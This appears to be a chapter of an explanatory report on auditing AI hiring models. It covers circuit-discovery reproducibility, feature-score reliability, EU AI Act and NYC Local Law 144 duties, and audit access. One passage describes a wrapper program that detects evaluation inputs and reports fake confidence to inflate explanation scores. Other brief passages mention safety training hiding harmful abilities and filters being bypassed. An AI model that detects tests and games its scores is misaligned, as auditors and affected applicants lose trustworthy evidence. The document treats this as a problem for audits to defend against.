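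End-to-end testing should therefore come first, because applicants experience the result of the whole chain. If the auditor finds a gap, she can look for its source by replacing one component at a time and repeating the test. These are invented results for the logistics firm:

| Version of the chain | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| As the firm uses it | 0.12 |
| Human transcripts instead of text recognition | 0.03 |
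| Another shortlisting model instead of model B | 0.05 |
| Another interview-ranking model | 0.11 |

Replacing either the text recognition or model B removes most of the gap, and the reductions add up to more than 0.12. The text recognition may garble more of the minority's applications, perhaps because it misreads unfamiliar names, and model B may give low scores to garbled text. Testing the parts separately could easily have missed this. The text recognition might be 98 per cent accurate for one group and 96 per cent for the other, which looks harmless, and model B treats the groups alike when the text is clean.

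To test that explanation, she could insert the same errors into clean applications from both groups and see whether model B lowers their scores. She needs the text that passed between the components, so the firm should keep it. She also needs permission to replace components, which a vendor might refuse if it sells the whole chain as a single product.

Once she has found the cause, someone has to deal with the consequences. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The firm could stop the harm by switching to human transcripts, correct it by rescoring the rejected applicants, and compensate people who lost a job because of it. Prevention is harder, because the company that supplies the text recognition may update it without telling the firm. The firm should keep a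 fixed set of test applications and run them through the whole chain regularly and after every update it knows about.

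## Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

An auditor can locate a fault in a chain of models by replacing one component at a time. Circuit discovery applies the same idea inside a single model to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. The auditor of model A might hope to report which components turn a postcode into a lower score. Her report would be of little use if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would have named different components.

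### How circuit discovery works

Researchers often study GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word separately. Counting each head's three inputs separately, there are 32,491 connections. To find the ones that matter, the analyst takes four steps:

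1. She writes a set of prompts and an altered version of each that removes the clue, for example by changing the names.
2. She scores each connection by how much the answer changes when that connection carries its value from the altered prompt.
3. She keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.
4. She runs the model on the original prompts with every other connection fixed at its altered value, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

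The last step gives a faithfulness score, which is calculated with the same formula as the normalised effect in activation patching. A score of 1 therefore means that the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour.

Testing 32,491 connections one at a time is slow. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a faster but less precise method that estimates every score from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. The analyst therefore has to choose a scoring method, as well as the prompts, alterations, replacement values, measure of success and circuit size, and textbooks do not settle any of these choices.

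### Thousands of analyses of one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small on the Anna-and-Tom task. The study crossed seven choices, with every option taken from published software. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim gave the part of the model that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

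The plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different claims:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

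*N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that led to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that led to the most common claim. If six of ten analysts studying model A attribute the penalty to early layers and four attribute it to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 0.53, and the modal share is 0.6.

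The flip rate for GPT-2 small was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, with a modal share of 41.1 per cent, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received both claims would reasonably think that one of the analysts had made a mistake.

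Standardising a single choice did not solve the problem. The table shows the flip rate among specifications that share the same option.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Remaining flip rate, % |
|---|---|
| Measure of the circuit's success | 59.4 |
| Values that replace the excluded activations | 70.1 |
| Objective used to score connections | 70.2 |
| Threshold for selecting the circuit | 70.7 |
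| Way of altering the prompts | 70.9 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3 |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1 |

The random seed hardly mattered here, unlike for the features of sparse autoencoders, but in this study it only determined which prompts were sampled. Simplifying the claim helped more, but not enough. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, yet pairs of specifications still disagreed on it 39.5 per cent of the time.

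### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a claim only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of dissenting analyses that the regulator will tolerate. With α at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, the commonest claim needs 95, 90 or 80 per cent of the specifications. At 41.1 per cent, the GPT-2 claim fails all three. The company would also have to list its specifications, cite a source for each option and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis was correct.

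The loosest version of the rule is quite lenient. If 80 per cent of a large set of analyses produced one claim and the rest all produced another, two analysts would still disagree 32 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8² − 0.2²).

A company could also pass by choosing which analyses to list. In the six-to-four example, leaving out three of the four analyses that reached a different conclusion raises the modal share from 0.6 to 6/7, or about 0.86. Or the company could word the claim so vaguely that every analysis supports it, as with "the behaviour depends on several layers". Someone independent would need to check both the list and the wording. The rule tests only reliability, so a wrong claim could still pass if all the listed methods shared the same error.

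### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size?

Mahale's specifications selected circuits of very different sizes. About a third contained 10 connections and more than a quarter contained 10,000, so it is not surprising that claims about them disagree. Size also affects the study's measure of overlap, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. The median pair scored 4 per cent, but a 10-connection circuit entirely inside a 10,000-connection one would score only 0.1 per cent.

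To remove the effect of size, Mahale reduced the claim to the dominant layers and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so circuit discovery does find something real about the model.

The 27 per cent is an average over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. With the fuller claims, the average is almost the same (27.5 per cent), but the rate was between 34 and 58 per cent at every size from 10 to 2,000 connections and zero at 5,000 and 10,000. The perfect agreement among the largest circuits means little, because even random circuits of 1,000 connections or more touched every component and all led to the same claim. For circuits small enough to explain anything, auditors who agreed on the size in advance would still often disagree.

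Other features of the study make the 73 per cent hard to apply elsewhere:

- It covers one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it when the paper came out.
- The threshold discarded 52.3 per cent of the specifications, and did so unevenly. It removed 0.3 per cent of those that used one measure of success and 77.9 per cent of those that used another, so the first measure supplied about half of the surviving claims instead of a quarter.
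- Every surviving specification counts equally. Real analysts tend to copy one another's settings, so two of them would probably agree more often than two random points on the grid.

The last point is only mildly reassuring, since analysts who agree because they copied the same settings have not confirmed each other's results.

### When several explanations are correct

Two analysts can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose model A has two components that detect minority districts, one from the postcode and the other from the name of a school. Either is enough to lower an applicant's score, and usually both detect the district. An analyst who starts by removing the postcode component sees no change, because the school component still lowers the score. She then cannot remove the school component without changing the score, so she reports a circuit based on schools. A colleague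 who starts by removing the school component reports a circuit based on postcodes. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour with no unnecessary components.

Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence and the criteria do not single out one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that listed every candidate explanation for some toy models. Several circuits met the field's usual criteria, as did several interpretations of what the circuits computed. More data would not remove this kind of disagreement. The auditor would have to add a criterion, such as reporting every component that can produce the penalty by itself, or settle for an explanation that correctly predicts what happens when she changes the model.

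Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different are different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used a mixture as a control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with words from other bands. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

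If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the 73 per cent would mostly measure differences in description. Mahale's reply is that they got different examples right. Two circuits agreed on whether they answered an example correctly 60.3 per cent of the time, when about 59.7 per cent would be expected by chance from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore almost zero:

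κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

This reply is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so they were poor explanations of the model. The largest were right 95 per cent of the time and agreed with one another on 92 per cent of examples. Their kappa is still low because their few mistakes fell on different examples, but for many purposes they behave alike. The two studies also varied different things, since Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale changed the method of analysis as well.

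Rephrasing the prompts can matter more than changing the words. Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences built from several templates. The circuits for these templates fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task. Given the copying results, a lack of overlap does not establish this, and an analyst should also test each circuit on the other templates. Either way, an auditor who tested only one style of job application could not assume that her circuit covered other styles.

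Unstable circuits can still be useful for changing a model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) extracted circuits for toxic text and for flattery from Gemma-2-2B, using two separate samples of examples for each behaviour. The circuits from the two samples overlapped by 77 per cent for toxic text and 58 per cent for flattery. Yet the directions built from them were nearly the same (cosines of 0.90 and 0.97), and pushing the model along those directions changed its behaviour by similar amounts. This small test suggests that a developer can sometimes rely on an intervention even when an auditor should not rely on the list of connections behind it.

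### Do features keep their scores?

Analysts face a similar problem when they use language models to describe and score the features of a sparse autoencoder. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

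ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes when the analyst repeats the measurement. If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 within them, the ICC is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects real differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as good.

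The table covers two of their four scores, detection and simulation. Detection is the kind of passage-prediction test that Korznikov and colleagues used. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
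| Random sample of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The scores stayed reliable when only the wording changed. Drawing a new random sample from the same texts made them almost completely unreliable (an estimate slightly below zero counts as no reliability). The ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance. Some features may be specific to one collection of texts, which would explain part of the result in the first row but not the result in the second.

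These results are compatible with Chanin's finding that the interpretability score of a sparse autoencoder varies by only about 1 per cent, because Chanin measured the average over many features, which can stay steady while individual features change rank. Van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly steady averages, with mean detection scores for Pythia between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An auditor can therefore have some confidence that a colleague would get a similar average for model A's features, but the colleague may well choose a different ten as the "most interpretable".

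Comparisons between sparse autoencoder designs are unreliable for the same reason. The design never accounted for more than 11 per cent of the variation in a score, and the parts of the procedure together always accounted for more. These shares are approximate because the experiments used one scoring model, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. The ICC can also be low because the features barely differ in quality, in which case it makes no sense to rank them.

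### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Many tools explain a decision by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most. Analysts usually score such an explanation by removing the highlighted parts and measuring how much the output changes, so they have to choose what to put in their place. Suppose a hiring model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for each month of experience and 0.1 for each certificate, and someone has 40 months and two certificates. Setting each to zero makes experience look more important, because the score falls by 0.4 without the experience and by 0.2 without the certificates. Adding the same small amount of random noise to each makes certificates look more important, because one certificate changes the score ten times as much as one month.

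Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for all such linear models, the best explanation method under one replacement is not the best under another. In tests of more than 15 methods on an image classifier, the ranking also depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Two honest analysts using different replacements could therefore recommend different methods, each with a score to support the choice.

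A dishonest vendor could do much more. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, studied two common scores for highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

If a model is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 per cent confident after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. A high value suggests that the explanation includes the words that mattered to the prediction.

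Hsia and colleagues wrapped a review classifier in a program that detected whether it had received a full review, only the highlighted words or only the remainder. The program returned the original model's answer for a full review, but reported almost no confidence in the predicted label for the remainder. With one highlighting method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for full reviews had not changed. With randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best real method achieved without the wrapper. Sufficiency rose less, by 0.05 on average for the reviews, because the classifier was already confident on the highlighted words alone.

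The trick works because a review with a tenth of its words missing doesn't look like a normal review. Using the trick takes deliberate effort, and Hsia and colleagues do not suggest that vendors are doing so. But an auditor with only black-box access to model A could not easily tell an honest score of 0.89 from a manufactured one. It would be better for her to replace a postcode with another real one, so that the altered application still looks genuine.

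### Declared choices, shared benchmarks and continuous review

The easiest remedy is for analysts to report what they did and repeat it with different settings. Van der Ben and colleagues ask analysts to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of random samples, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. They also propose repeating the scoring on several random samples before interpreting the scores, and being wary if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. For circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends bootstrap resampling, in which the analyst repeatedly samples prompts from the original set, with replacement, and checks how much the circuit changes.

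Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select. They also warn against a common shortcut in testing circuits, which is to keep every outgoing connection from any component that sends at least one selected connection. This shortcut restores much of the model that the circuit was supposed to exclude, and it raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

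Barez and colleagues propose that analysts report stability alongside four other qualities: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the result. They acknowledge that the passing thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five qualities could require too many resources for large studies.

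*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark with a public leaderboard that ranks circuit-finding methods on test data entrants cannot see. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes to avoid choosing one arbitrarily. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Hidden test data make it harder to tune a method to particular examples, but they do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. A good rank also doesn't guarantee that two analysts who use the method on the same model will get the same circuit.

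*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into auditing guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence. If someone refuted an assumption, it would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it.

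Formal standards could lock in a young field's habits before anyone knows which are good, so Lan and colleagues argue that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum details to report for experiments on gene activity. Getting people to take part is harder, because checking someone else's circuit earns a researcher much less credit than publishing a new one. The proposed platform would give reviewers public portfolios as an incentive, but Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited the users it would need.

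## What do laws require, and what would auditors need to see?

The guidelines that Lan and colleagues propose would be voluntary, but a vendor of hiring software has to obey the law. The European Union's AI Act requires a lot of information about a system's data, design and effects, but does not specify most of the metrics. New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less information, but its rules prescribe one statistic and how to calculate it.

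### What the EU asks of a hiring model

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. The vendors of models A and B are therefore providers, and the logistics firm is a deployer.

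Article 10 requires a provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data should also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Model A's vendor would have to examine the managers' ten years of decisions, but the Act doesn't specify which statistic to use or how large a disparity is acceptable.

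To compare ethnic groups, the vendor needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process such data when a bias check strictly requires it. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They may not transfer the data to other parties or give them access to it. Read literally, this could stop an outside auditor from seeing the records needed to calculate the parity gap. The auditor might have to send the vendor a program to run on the records and receive only the totals.

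Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- how the provider developed the system, including any pre-trained models from other companies and how it modified them
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- how the system's components feed into one another
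- the metrics for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory effects, with signed and dated test reports
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used
- why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate.

This documentation would expose the gap in model B's history, because its vendor could not truthfully complete the first item. It might not expose model A's bias, because the vendor has to report some metric for discriminatory effects but chooses which one. Model A's accuracy is 86 per cent for the majority (430 correct decisions of 500) and 84 per cent for the minority (420 of 500), but the model makes opposite mistakes in the two groups. It shortlists 65 unsuitable majority applicants but 10 unsuitable minority ones, and it rejects 5 suitable majority applicants but 70 suitable minority ones.

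Annex IV does not require a probe, a circuit or a lineage test. A provider that filed a claim about a circuit would not have to meet Mahale's proposed rule on agreement between analyses. Providers also assess their own compliance for all uses in Annex III except biometric systems, which can require an assessment by an outside body.

### Metrics left to unfinished standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15) but sets no minimum. The provider must declare that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows such a standard has met the duties it covers.

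These standards are late. The delay is a main reason the European Union's 2026 regulation postpones the high-risk duties, according to its recitals, which also cite missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Without the standards, vendors have no official European limit on acceptable bias. The finished standards may not set one either, since a standard can prescribe how to test for bias without limiting the result.

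| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Training-data summaries for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | 27 July 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Data, documentation and accuracy duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

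The Act therefore takes full effect only in 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Some systems may remain exempt even then, because a high-risk system already on the market before the date its rules take effect falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If model A's vendor starts selling it in mid-2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the duty to examine the managers' decisions might never apply. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

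### What a rejected applicant can ask

According to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

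A rejected applicant would therefore ask the logistics firm, not the vendor. The firm could truthfully answer that model A scored her 0.43 and that it shortlists only people who score above 0.5. It is unclear whether this answer would be enough, or whether the firm would also have to find out that her postcode lowered the score. Article 86 includes no measure of an explanation's accuracy, so it sets no limit on the errors that can build up along a chain of models.

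The starting date is also open to dispute. Most of the Act applied from 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading applicants already have the right. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, and a deployer could argue that no hiring system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

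### Base models and the companies that modify them

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and often serve as base models. Article 53 requires their providers to publish a summary of the training content, using an official template. The template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual documents. The logistics firm could learn from a summary that model B's base was trained on a certain website. The summary would not show whether the training content included the firm's leaked applications, or how much of them the model had memorised, which is the kind of evidence that mattered to the Munich court.

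A company that modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating it this way if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If model B's vendor fine-tuned such a model on 10 million tokens of CVs, it would use 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is 1/500,000 of the one-third threshold, so the vendor would not have to publish a summary of the CVs.

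The computation used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. For example, Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls by fine-tuning it on only 10,000 short lists of numbers.

The vendor would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider, because it turned a general model into a hiring tool. Under the amended Article 25, it must also have a written agreement with the base model's supplier about the information and technical access that the supplier will provide. The exemption for suppliers of many free and open-source components does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, a breach of the agreement requirement can bring a fine, which EdLaw says is capped at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Model B's vendor does not know who the supplier is, so it might first have to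 run a lineage test to find out.

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates that they use it, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's rules define the central statistic:

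impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. Model A's impact ratio for the minority is 0.28/0.52 = 0.54, and model B's is 0.40/0.40 = 1. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

The formula leaves some choice. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 310 majority and 190 minority applicants score above model A's median, the rates are 0.62 and 0.38, and the impact ratio is 0.61 instead of 0.54 for the same model and applicants.

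The impact ratio can also make a disparity look larger or smaller than the parity gap does. Shortlisting rates of 4 and 2 per cent have a gap of 0.02 but a ratio of 0.5. Rates of 96 and 72 per cent have a gap of 0.24, the same as model A, but a ratio of 0.75.

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. With 500 applicants in each group, a 95 per cent confidence interval for model A's ratio runs from about 0.46 to 0.63. With 25 in each group and the same rates, it runs from about 0.26 to 1.12, so the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. The rules require her to report the number of applicants but not the confidence interval.

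Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer could publish model A's 0.54 and still comply with the city's law. Other discrimination laws might still prohibit using the model. Testing tools separately can understate the disparity in a hiring chain. If the minority passes each of two independent stages at 0.8 times the majority's rate, its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the majority's.

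### Do employers comply?

The New York State Comptroller's office audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

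These were only potential violations, but small differences in judgement can't easily explain a ratio of 17 to 1. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to an account of the audit on 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. The logistics firm could publish nothing on the grounds that its managers make the real decisions, and someone checking its website could not tell whether it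 used a tool.

### What a disclosure score measures

Where the law requires developers to publish little, outsiders can still put pressure on them by scoring what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies.

For the 2025 edition, two members of Wan and colleagues' team independently scored 13 companies on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The average initial score was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore about (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.75, so the scoring is fairly reliable, at least among colleagues who share an understanding of the criteria.

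Finding the information is less reliable. Six companies did not submit reports, so the team searched for their disclosures and had an AI agent repeat the search. The agent found information the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for 8. Companies could then challenge or add to the initial results, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort people put into finding and defending the evidence.

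The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress on transparency has reversed. But only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified, split or merged from old ones. Some indicators also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

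The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. Comparing the two averages therefore cannot show how much transparency declined, or whether it declined overall.

Two details give better evidence of the trend. AI21 Labs published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The index team could measure the trend properly by scoring the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, though nine would cover very little. The 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's website.

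Even a perfect score would show only that the company had made the required statements, because the team does not inspect the model to check them. For example, seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs depended on, but the index does not include a lineage test to confirm the answers. A company can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks some information and naming whoever has it. This sensibly rewards candour, but an auditor still would not have the information.

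None of the companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test data. Readers of their published results therefore cannot tell how much of a model's score comes from memorisation, just as model B's buyer cannot tell how much of the 85 per cent accuracy does.

### Is black-box access enough?

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, different people will be able to see different things.

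| Who | What the Act lets them see |
|---|---|
| A rejected applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| The public | A summary of a general-purpose model's training data |
| The firm using the system | Instructions for use, including the declared accuracy |
| A national regulator | Documentation and datasets, with source code as a last resort |

This table omits an independent auditor hired by the firm because the Act gives her no right of access. The vendor could let her send applications to model A and refuse all other access. Even the regulator's right to source code may not cover the model's weights, and without them the code reveals little about what the model has learned.

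Casper and colleagues argue that such black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the score, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of relying on trial and error. She can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether safety training has only hidden a harmful ability. Examining the system's components separately also helps, because a good filter can make a dangerous model look safe until someone bypasses the filter.

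The experiments on planted behaviours complicate this argument, because the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests were black-box ones, and some white-box tools made the auditing agent less successful. But an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box test, so the extra access can hurt an audit only if the auditor uses it badly. It is harder to decide whether the extra information is worth the risk to the developer.

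Developers worry that an auditor might leak the weights or have them stolen. A competitor who obtained them could copy a model that was expensive to train. Details of the training methods are also valuable, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose training data, and publishing a model's risks could increase their legal liability.

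Some of these concerns are reasonable, but companies act on them inconsistently. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. One company that declined to take part told the team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold some information, but both disclose how they protect their model weights from theft.

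Auditors can also examine confidential material without publishing it or taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run tests remotely through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks, as they do in other kinds of audit. Because the company controls the interface, auditors would still need to confirm that the model they examined was the one the company sells. The dispute over Reflection 70B shows how hard that can be to confirm afterwards.

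### Outside evaluators

Some developers already give trusted outsiders more access than the public has, but they disclose little about these arrangements. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate their models' risks. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users had it. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

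An evaluator working under contract depends for access on the company she assesses. She will often have to keep what she sees confidential, but she should be free to report whether it changed her conclusion, and in which direction.
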